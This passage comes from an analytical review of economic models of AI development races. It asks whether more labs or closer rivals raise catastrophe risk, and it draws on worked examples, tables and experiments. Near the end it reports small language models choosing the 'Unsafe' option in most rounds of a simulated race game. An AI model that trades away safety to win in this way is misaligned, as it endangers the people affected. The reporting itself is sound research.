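To separate the effect of the number of teams from that of their closeness, a model would have to set the teams' positions directly. The modeller would choose the gap between the top two teams, then add others behind them without moving either. The importance of skill would need its own parameter, like *k* above, so that widening the gap did not also change how much a team gains by cutting corners.

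Those changes would not be enough. With full information and equal enmity, a third-placed team would still have no effect, because the highest score always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. Testing whether the number of teams matters at a fixed gap requires a model in which trailing teams can affect the outcome, perhaps by winning through luck or causing disasters of their own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues include both possibilities and give luck a parameter separate from μ, but their race has only two states, so *n* cannot vary. Other models also fix either the number of competitors or the gap between them. A 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, has two firms advancing towards a rising safety threshold. Gan's own model allows any number of developers but makes them equally capable, so it isolates the effect of number at a gap of zero.

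## When developers are equally matched, does having more of them raise the risk?

In most models of equally matched developers, adding a developer raises the risk. How much it rises depends on whether the newcomer takes staff and computing power from existing developers or brings its own, and on whether its research creates additional danger. Adding developers can also make them more cautious, for example if each would rather wait and learn from a rival's release. The developers in these models all start level, so closeness cannot explain differences in risk between small and large races.

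### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays development.

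*Fragmentation* means splitting the same industry resources among more firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it increases both total speed and the probability that AGI, once it arrives, leads to catastrophe. The industry has the same total computing power and staff, but devotes more of them to speed.

A simplified example, which is not their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose *n* equal firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each spends a fraction *f* of its part on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and the winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability *f*. A firm gets 1 if it wins without causing a catastrophe, and 0 otherwise.

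If one firm raises *f* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*f*), and each win is worth 1 − *f*. Its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters to the firm only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

*f* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1).

A single firm would spend almost everything on safety, because nobody could overtake it. Two firms spend a third of the pool on speed, three spend 40 percent and five spend 44 percent, because a firm with more rivals has more wins to take from them and fewer of its own to protect. The probability of catastrophe rises with the share spent on speed.

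This kind of result fits cases where a company splits in two, or where employees leave to found a rival and take some of the investors' money with them. It fits less well when a government or a rich company enters with money that would not otherwise have gone into AI.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than this, but they still race when it is larger, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value for them.

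In UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the research, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race. Since the other firms are racing, it may as well race too and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the winner's AI causes a catastrophe 60 percent of the time. The winner can expect 40 from the good outcomes and −60 from the bad ones, a total of −20. A firm that stays out while two others race can expect −60. If it joins them and wins a third of the time, it can expect about −47. Joining is better than staying out, although all three firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

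In this example, AGI is worth having only if the risk is below 50 percent. Adding firms raises the risk, and the critical market size is the number of firms at which the risk crosses 50 percent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of two rivals who each decide when to move. The shared catastrophe does not affect whether either rival prefers to move first or let the other do so, because it is equally bad for both whoever moves first.

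The argument holds only if one firm's withdrawal would make little difference to the risk. In the example, the third firm would be better off leaving if that cut the risk from 60 percent to below 47 percent. A drop that large seems more likely when there are three firms than when there are thirty, so the argument for staying is stronger in a crowded race.

The effect of limiting computing power also depends on the critical market size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the probability of catastrophe changes direction at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small market and lower it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit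 the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

### A cautious public entrant

According to UChicago Harris, a new government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could reduce the risk by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful.

A safer entrant can lower the overall risk, partly through averaging. Suppose private firms' systems have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a public project with a 10 percent chance joins the race. If the project wins a quarter of the time and the firms don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls from 40 to 32.5 percent. The firms may also become more careful, since losing to a cautious developer is less frightening than losing to a reckless one.

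Both benefits depend on the public project having a real chance of winning. A small project whose models are two years behind the leaders' would take no wins from the private firms and give them little reason to relax. A project large enough to win might also face political pressure to hurry, particularly if a foreign rival seemed close. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accordingly claim only that cautious public entry can improve welfare "in some environments".

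### When each lab brings its own computing power

Gan assumes that each lab has its own computing power, which does not shrink when another lab joins. The share for safety stays fixed at 5 percent, so a lab that races harder takes computing power away from customers, whereas in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it takes directly from safety.

Speed is still dangerous, because safety knowledge builds up over time and a faster lab has less of it when it reaches each level of capability. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

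The *value of a month*, *V*, is how much finishing one month later would reduce the cumulative hazard. When labs spend half their computing power on capability research, *V* is 8.3 percent a month. A one-month delay would then lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

In the baseline, *V* rises as labs spend more on research. They speed up until it reaches a level that Gan calls the *hurdle*, which for *N* equally capable labs is

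*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

A higher hurdle means a faster race. The symbols are:

- *r*, the monthly discount rate, is how much less a payoff is worth to a lab for each month it has to wait. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ, the contest sensitivity, is how strongly the commercial prize depends on arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075, a head start of one month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a head start of a year multiplies them by 2.5.
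- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The rest is the value that each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, even if it loses. Gan makes the prize three times as large as the value that one lab keeps, so with three labs π is one half.

The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains by finishing a month earlier with the danger this adds. The lab gains *r* because its payoff comes sooner, and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* because it is more likely to win the prize. Each lab is responsible for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so the danger it adds by finishing earlier is *V*/*N*. Setting this equal to the sum of the gains and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle.

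Adding labs therefore matters in two ways. Each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger, which replaces *r* with *Nr* and magnifies the effect of the contest. Each lab also has more rivals from which it could take the prize.

In the table, π falls as labs join because more of the industry's total value is then in the amounts that labs keep whether they win or lose. The hurdles for one and five labs follow from the formula. With one lab, the hurdle is *r*, the same as under a rule that sets a common pace for every lab.

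| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power on capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The second lab adds 47 percentage points of risk, the third adds 22 and the fourth adds 6. The fifth adds nothing because with four labs, they already use 95 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the model reserves the other 5 percent for safety.

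These percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan takes the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that three labs spend half of their computing power on capability research. The three-lab row is therefore an input, and the model's results are the differences between that row and the others. Those differences also depend on κ. If the contest were half as sensitive to arrival dates, the risk with three labs would be 49 percent, slightly below the table's figure for two labs.

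### How rivals respond when one slows down

The two models also differ on whether one cautious developer can slow the others. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab slows down slightly depends on the number of labs, *N*. They slow down too only if the ratio of the prize to the value that each lab keeps is more than *N*(*N* − 2). Gan's baseline ratio is 3. With two labs the threshold is 0, so the rival slows down. With three labs the threshold equals the baseline ratio, so the rivals don't respond to a small change. With four labs the threshold is 8, so the rivals would speed up if they had room to.

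The difference comes from each lab's chance of winning. A lab that already wins half the time has less to gain from further effort when its only rival slows down. If a lab wins only a quarter of the time, it has a better chance when its rivals slow down, so extra speed is worth more to it.

A large change has more effect. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three made the same cut, the risk would fall to 6 percent.

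### When each lab is a separate source of danger

Gan's main results assume that the industry's total danger, at a given research share, does not depend on the number of labs. Adding a fourth lab to three therefore makes each lab's research a quarter less dangerous. Gan makes this assumption to isolate how the number of labs affects incentives and does not present it as a description of how AI risk works.

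In an alternative version, each lab's research remains just as dangerous when another lab joins. A lab in a larger industry then has no reason to give less weight to the danger of its own haste, so only the contest for the prize can change its incentives. The contest's part of the hurdle is 6.8 percent a month for two labs, 7.5 for three, 7.2 for four and 6.8 for five. It peaks at three labs, and additional rivals beyond that make each lab slightly less eager to race.

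The peak occurs at three labs because an extra rival has two opposing effects. It lowers each lab's chance of winning, so a one-month head start adds less to that chance. But it also reduces each lab's expected share of the prize, so each has less to lose from a catastrophe. The second effect is stronger up to three labs, and the first is stronger beyond that. The peak would move to four labs if the prize were eight times the value that each lab keeps, and to five if it were 15 times.

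This version changes the interpretation of the main results. Beyond three labs, the hurdle in the table keeps rising only because each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the danger, while the prize by itself would lower the hurdle.

Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan computes, from one lab to five, because each lab is another source of danger. If every lab kept spending half of its computing power on capability research, the risk would be 60 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, 84 percent with four and 90 percent with five. The labs' choices make the risk slightly lower than this with four or five labs, but it still rises with each one added. Gan calls this a numerical result and does not claim that it always holds.

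### More chances of one reckless developer

More developers can raise the risk even if none of them changes its behaviour. Suppose each of n developers has a 10 percent chance of releasing something disastrous, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19 percent for two developers, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Several well-intentioned people each judge whether an action is safe, and any one of them can take it alone. Whether anyone takes it depends on the most optimistic judgement, which is more likely to be badly wrong when there are more people. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI development may be subject to the curse, with the least cautious actor determining the outcome.

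Developers with no interest in beating one another could still suffer from the curse, so making the prize smaller or easier to share would not remove it. Developers could reduce it by deferring to one another's doubts, as could a rule that nobody releases a system until several others agree that it is safe.

The figures of 19, 41 and 65 percent assume that developers make mistakes independently. If they all use the same methods and safety tests, they may all make the same mistakes, and if their mistakes overlap completely, the risk stays at 10 percent for any number of developers. The figures also assume that every developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, and reckless developers are no faster than careful ones, the risk is again 10 percent. But if a reckless developer always beats careful ones, the risk with five developers is still 41 percent.

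*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which recklessness does help a team win. Unsafe teams work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but lose everything with probability *p*. Teams tend to copy whatever has worked for others. When the final prize is large and can be won soon, there are values of *p* for which unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off if all teams were safe. For two teams, these values run from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*), or from 33 to 78 percent if unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast.

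Han and colleagues describe their findings as robust to the number of teams and mention a change in an upper bound as the main difference. That change can be large. The upper limit for two teams is the point at which safe and unsafe behaviour pay equally well for a team that thinks its rival is as likely to be safe as unsafe. We can extend the calculation to *N* teams by treating every possible number of unsafe rivals as equally likely. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if all its rivals are safe too, and the upper limit becomes

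1 − 1/(*sN*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*)).

With *s* = 1.5, the upper limit is 88 percent for three teams and 94 percent for five, while the lower limit stays at 33 percent. More teams therefore widen the range in which safety loses out, because a single unsafe team can keep all the safe teams from winning the prize.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates races between two developers at a time and varies how many of these races each developer takes part in. It finds almost no difference between developers that each compete with four others, with eight or with everyone, but less unsafe behaviour when some developers have many more rivals than others. Since every race has two competitors, these results don't show whether adding competitors to a race raises the risk.

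### Waiting for a rival to go first

A firm can also learn from its rival. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each decide whether to release a new AI technology now or test it first and perhaps release it later. A release shows whether the technology is safe. If the two firms' technologies are similar, the firm that waits learns about its own product while its rival takes the risk of releasing first.

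Suppose the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance that they are unsafe. If they are safe, the market is worth 100 in each of two periods. If there is a disaster, the firms that have released share a total loss of 100 and then withdraw their products. A firm that waits can run a private test, which sometimes fails to detect an unsafe product but never rejects a safe one. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

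The table applies the formulas of Choi and colleagues to three cases. The middle columns show what one firm can expect.

| Unsafe products that testing detects | First firm's later market share | Both release | Both wait | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 10 | 9.2 | 4 | 16 | Both wait |
| 90% | 60% | 10 | 14.3 | 4 | 16 | Both wait |
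| 90% | 90% | 10 | 14.3 | 16 | 4 | Both release |

In the first case, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither releases, although both would earn slightly more if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In the third case, each firm does better by releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and each expects to earn 10 instead of 14.3. This race to the bottom differs from the second case only in the size of the first firm's advantage.

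"Insufficient" here is judged by the firms' joint profits. The delay may benefit the public, because firms pay for only part of the harm a disaster would cause. Choi and colleagues show that when the harm to society is large, the best outcome is usually that neither firm releases in the first period.

This is evidence against the view that competition always makes firms hurry, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of the number of competitors. The model always has two firms and compares the choices they make separately with those they would make together. With more firms, each might be more confident that another would go first, and so more tempted to wait. But each would also have more rivals that could take its customers while it waited. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

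The reason for waiting also holds only if a firm can survive a disaster and learn from it. In the model, a disaster reveals the danger, and the firm can withdraw the product before it does further harm. This could happen with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a coding agent that deletes customers' data. But if the first serious failure were a permanent loss of control over an AI system, the firm that had waited could not use what it learned.

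### Discouragement by numbers

Having more competitors can also lead each one to try less. In a Tullock contest, a standard economic model, each contestant's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total spending. With a prize of 100 and *n* equal contestants, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*², which is 25 with two contestants, about 22 with three, 16 with five and 9 with ten. Each spends less as the contest grows because an extra unit of spending does less to improve its chances.

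Total spending nevertheless rises, from 50 with two contestants to 67 with three, 80 with five and 90 with ten. If all spending on AI research is equally risky, adding contestants therefore raises the risk. But the risk falls if only the winner's system can cause a disaster and a bigger research effort makes that system more dangerous.

The prediction that each contestant tries less appears to contradict the fixed-pool model, in which firms with more rivals put more into speed. The models differ in whether a competitor's losses depend on winning. Money spent on a contest is lost whether or not the contestant wins, so spending is harder to justify when winning is unlikely. Neglecting safety harms a firm mainly if it wins, so the expected harm falls with its chance of winning. A developer in a crowded race could therefore reasonably spend less on AI overall and also devote a smaller share of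 that spending to safety.

Discouragement can also limit how many developers enter. In Tullock's model, each contestant expects to keep 100/*n*² after subtracting its spending on effort, which is 25 with two contestants, 6.25 with four and 4 with five. If entry costs 5, perhaps because even a basic attempt requires an expensive training run, four contestants can each expect a profit, but a fifth would expect a loss.

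## When the number of developers is fixed, what does a smaller gap do?

In a race between two developers, a smaller gap usually adds danger, because the leader has less time to be careful before its rival overtakes it. But a larger gap can add danger if the follower gambles because it is behind, or if the leader is so far ahead that it sees no point in waiting for the follower. Nearly all the models that vary the gap have exactly two developers, so they show the effect of closeness while the number of developers stays fixed.

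### The lead as room for caution

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI leaders must either "slow down and risk falling behind, or press ahead and risk losing control". A lead makes slowing down less risky. A developer six months ahead can stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before a follower moving at the leader's old speed catches up.

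The lead runs out sooner if the follower also learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models one leader and one follower. The follower does its own research, and the spread of knowledge closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Suppose, to simplify, that the follower's research adds one unit of capability a month and the spread of knowledge closes 10 percent of the gap. A leader six units ahead that stops completely then loses its lead in 4.7 months instead of six.

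Slowing down also reduces the lead a developer can keep. The gap settles at ten units if the leader advances by two units a month, and at five if the leader advances by one and a half.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply the argument to two states that each choose between pausing to maximise safety and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful. When one is well ahead, it may pause because it still expects to win, while the other races in the hope of overtaking it. The model has only two players, which Roussel and colleagues justify by the concentration of computing power and talent, so it cannot show what an entrant would do.

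### Why a follower may gamble

A follower's recklessness matters more if the follower can win by luck, as in the race between two states that Emery-Xu and colleagues study. They assume that both states take part, so their model cannot show the effect of entry.

When enmity is 1, we can work out each state's safety level from its chance of winning, *P*. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε*mP*(1 − *P*), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, and each extra win is worth *s*. The cost is ε*P*. Setting the two equal gives

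*s* = 1/(*m*(1 − *P*)).

A state is therefore careful when it is likely to win but not when it is likely to lose. The table shows the solution for two states that know each other's capabilities, with *m* = 10. At that value, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 73 percent of the time.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Leader wins | Risk of disaster |
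|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 82% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 89% | 18% |

The follower becomes more reckless as it falls behind, but the leader's extra caution has a larger effect, so the risk falls. At a gap of 1, more than half of the remaining risk comes from the 11 percent of races that the follower wins.

However, risk need not rise steadily as the gap shrinks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states decide when to deploy a technology they do not yet know how to make safe. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up adds danger. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower cuts corners on safety while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches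 up.

### Where two level firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how far competition pushes a dangerous technology. Two firms start level and advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is advancing, a disaster can occur that would end all profits. Its hazard depends on the level of the leading technology and typically rises with it. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep the profits from what they have built.

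After its rival stops, a firm continues as long as the percentage rate at which further progress raises its profit exceeds the hazard, which is the risk of losing that profit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a market, and a firm one unit ahead gets 73 percent of it. In one illustration, a firm's profit rises with its own technology at a rate of 0.3 plus its rival's market share, and the hazard at technology level *x* is 0.2e^(0.4*x*). The table shows where the second firm stops, depending on where the first one did.

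| First firm stops at | Second firm stops at | Final gap | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 44% |
| 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 78% |

The second firm takes more risk when its rival is closer, because more of the market is left to win. If its rival never got started, the firm already has most of the customers and so has less to gain.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier ends up between the first row and the last in every equilibrium. Neither firm goes past 3.5 because, at that point, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If they could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose 1.0, where the chance of disaster is only 22 percent. Neither gains market share when they move together, so the only benefit of continuing is the growth of 0.3.

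This is a clear case of closeness adding risk at a fixed number of firms, but the result depends largely on an assumption about profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain in profit from a firm's own progress. In another of their examples, that gain is the same however advanced the rival is. The second firm then stops at the same point whether its rival is level or far behind, so the gap has no effect.

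In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes the firms stop earlier. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which also has two players, a more severe catastrophe instead widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss. The results differ because each player there treats its rival's haste as fixed, whereas a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can get its rival to stop by stopping first.

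### Slow news of a rival's stop

That influence depends on the rival learning that the firm has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that this news arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the rival keeps making progress, so the firm that stopped loses ground and a disaster can still happen. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain.

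In the numerical example, perpetual racing is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, even though racing leads to a disaster after one unit on average. If a firm stops when the average delay is 15 units, there is only about a 6 percent chance that the news gets through before a disaster. That chance is still worth taking because safety is worth several times as much as continuing to race. Even with longer delays, perpetual racing is only the worst equilibrium, and there are others in which both firms stop.

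When news travels faster, both firms eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, so they go past the point where they would have stopped if news were instant. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

Faster news can backfire if the firms distrust each other. In the same example, if each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational and a 92 percent chance that it will race forever, rational firms can still stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 units of time. If news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. A firm is willing to stop first only if the delay is below 0.6 units.

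Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for an upper limit on the frontier extends to more than two firms. But all the firms in their model start together, so it doesn't cover late entrants.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also model two firms but let them slow down and speed up again. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which represents progress in safety research and in the institutions that manage AI. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard that may grow with the firm's distance from the threshold, and a pause removes the hazard only once the threshold catches up.

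A firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1. If both move along with the threshold, which they call pacing, each firm's profit grows at 0.5. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to growth, which is worth the danger only if the hazard is below 0.5.

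A firm whose rival always races faces a different choice. Slowing from 1 to 0.5 costs it 1 in growth, because the rival's speed stays the same. It will slow down alone only if the hazard is above 1. This gives three regions:

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
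| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that gives racing from the threshold the same value. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms gain less by getting ahead of it. At *g* = 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

In the pacing equilibrium, two level firms race while they are below the safety threshold and match its speed once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, both pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, both race even in this more cooperative equilibrium, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and expose them to the hazard for too long. With the example's constant hazard of 0.9 and discount rate of 3, they pause only if they are no more than 0.06 above the threshold, a distance the threshold covers in about 0.12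 units of time.

### When one firm is ahead

In the same equilibrium, a follower always races until it catches up, though the leader decides whether to let it catch up. The follower's racing adds no danger, because danger depends only on the leader's capability.

Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader that is exactly on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of the follower. If the leader races, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows to the threshold's speed, they are worth 0.340 times that rate if the follower keeps racing after drawing level, and 0.370 times if the follower slows to the same speed. Whether the leader slows down therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

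In the same equations, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader slows down only if it is less than about 0.29 ahead. A leader further ahead races because it would have to wait longer for the follower and for the joint restraint that makes slowing down worthwhile. A smaller gap therefore makes the leader more careful here, contrary to the argument that a lead gives room for caution. Above a hazard of 1, the leader on the threshold slows down however large the gap is.

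The two results differ because *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a race with no finish line. When the first developer to finish wins a lasting prize, one with a long lead can be careful and still win. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lead only raises current profits, and the leader gives it up in return for a safer future. A model with a lasting prize better fits a race for a decisive strategic advantage, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* better fits companies that expect to keep selling to the same customers for years. Its model does not cover entry, since both firms are present throughout.

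### Knowing how large the gap is

A developer can respond only to the gap it thinks exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Which effect is larger depends on how much luck affects who wins. In a case with high enmity (*e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44), public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6, and safer below that.

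Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the danger of a visible, narrow gap. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no comparable race. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and South Africa may have had no rival inclined to race it.

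AI developers can also hide a gap by keeping their best models internal. In an extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. Two firms on the threshold can agree to pace, but either can race secretly until the other notices. With the values used above and a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives only if the delay is at most 0.61 units of time. A firm could build a secret lead of about 0.3 in that time. If the hazard is above 1, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

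### What a third developer would change

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows every team's capability responds only to its nearest rival, provided enmity is equal. In the market-sharing example from *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm's reason to continue depends on the combined market share of all its rivals. We can extend this example by adding a third firm to the two level ones.

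| Third firm | Level firms stop by | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 78% |
| Stuck at zero | 3.5 | 78% |
| Stopped one unit behind | 3.7 | 82% |
| Level with the others | 3.9 | 85% |

The leaders now respond to every firm in the field, but close rivals count for more. A firm one unit behind takes 37 percent as much of the market as a firm level with the leaders, and a firm two units behind takes 14 percent as much. About seven firms two units behind would therefore have the same effect as one level firm, so enough laggards could substitute for closeness.

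How many it would take depends on how strongly the market rewards being ahead. Under Gan's baseline, which is assumed rather than measured, a developer a year behind the leader still counts about 40 percent as much as one level with the leader. If customers were three times as sensitive to differences in technology, a firm one unit behind would count only 5 percent as much as a level firm, and almost only the nearest rival would matter.

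A third developer could also upset restraint between the first two, because it is one more rival that might not stop. A distant rival is less of an immediate problem in the two-firm models, because only work at the frontier creates danger. Two leaders who were pacing their work could keep doing so until the third developer caught up. If it was two years behind and advanced no faster than they had, they would have at least two years, unless it learned from their work.

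## Do experiments and other industries show more corner-cutting with more rivals or with closer ones?

Studies of other industries link corner-cutting both to more rivals and to closer ones. Garages in New York State pass more cars in emissions tests when they have more competitors nearby, and stock-car drivers crash more often when others are close behind them in the rankings. None of these studies varies the number of rivals and the gaps between them independently, so they can't show which matters more. Two experiments designed to resemble AI races add little, because neither controls how far apart the players are and only one has more than two players.

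### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people online to play rival technology companies. Their game builds on the race that Han and colleagues modelled. In each round, two players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player then sees the other's choice and both positions. A race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last.

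Players earn money in every round. The table shows what one player gets.

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever is ahead at the end also wins a prize of 100, and players who tie get 50 each. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the experimental condition. Players who tie face the same risk, and losers face none.

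These rules make even a tiny lead valuable. If a race lasts the expected nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, they tie and each earns 59. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright. Even in the 90 percent condition, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the player earns about 99 on average.

Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions, the main one being that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The data did not support this prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both conditions, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent condition that the researchers added later. Players'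 willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after these predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In a regression without interaction terms, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

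The effect of falling behind is much less certain. In the most detailed of six regressions, each step behind raises the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34 percent, but only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The *p*-value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 when the regression omits the player's first-round choice. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, each step *ahead* instead raises the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 19 percent. The regressions without interactions also suggest that players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

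Even solid evidence that position affects risk-taking would not show that closeness does. If players take more risk when they are behind and less when they are ahead, narrowing the gap makes the leader less careful and the follower more careful. Whether the race becomes more dangerous then depends on which change is larger and on who is likely to win, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Fernández Domingos and Han could not compare pairs assigned small gaps with pairs assigned large ones, because every pair in their experiment started level and any gap resulted from the players' own choices.

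### Races between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had large language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, made 6,120 decisions in 180 races with three to five players. All the players in a race were copies of the same model. The table shows how often the models chose Unsafe.

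| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

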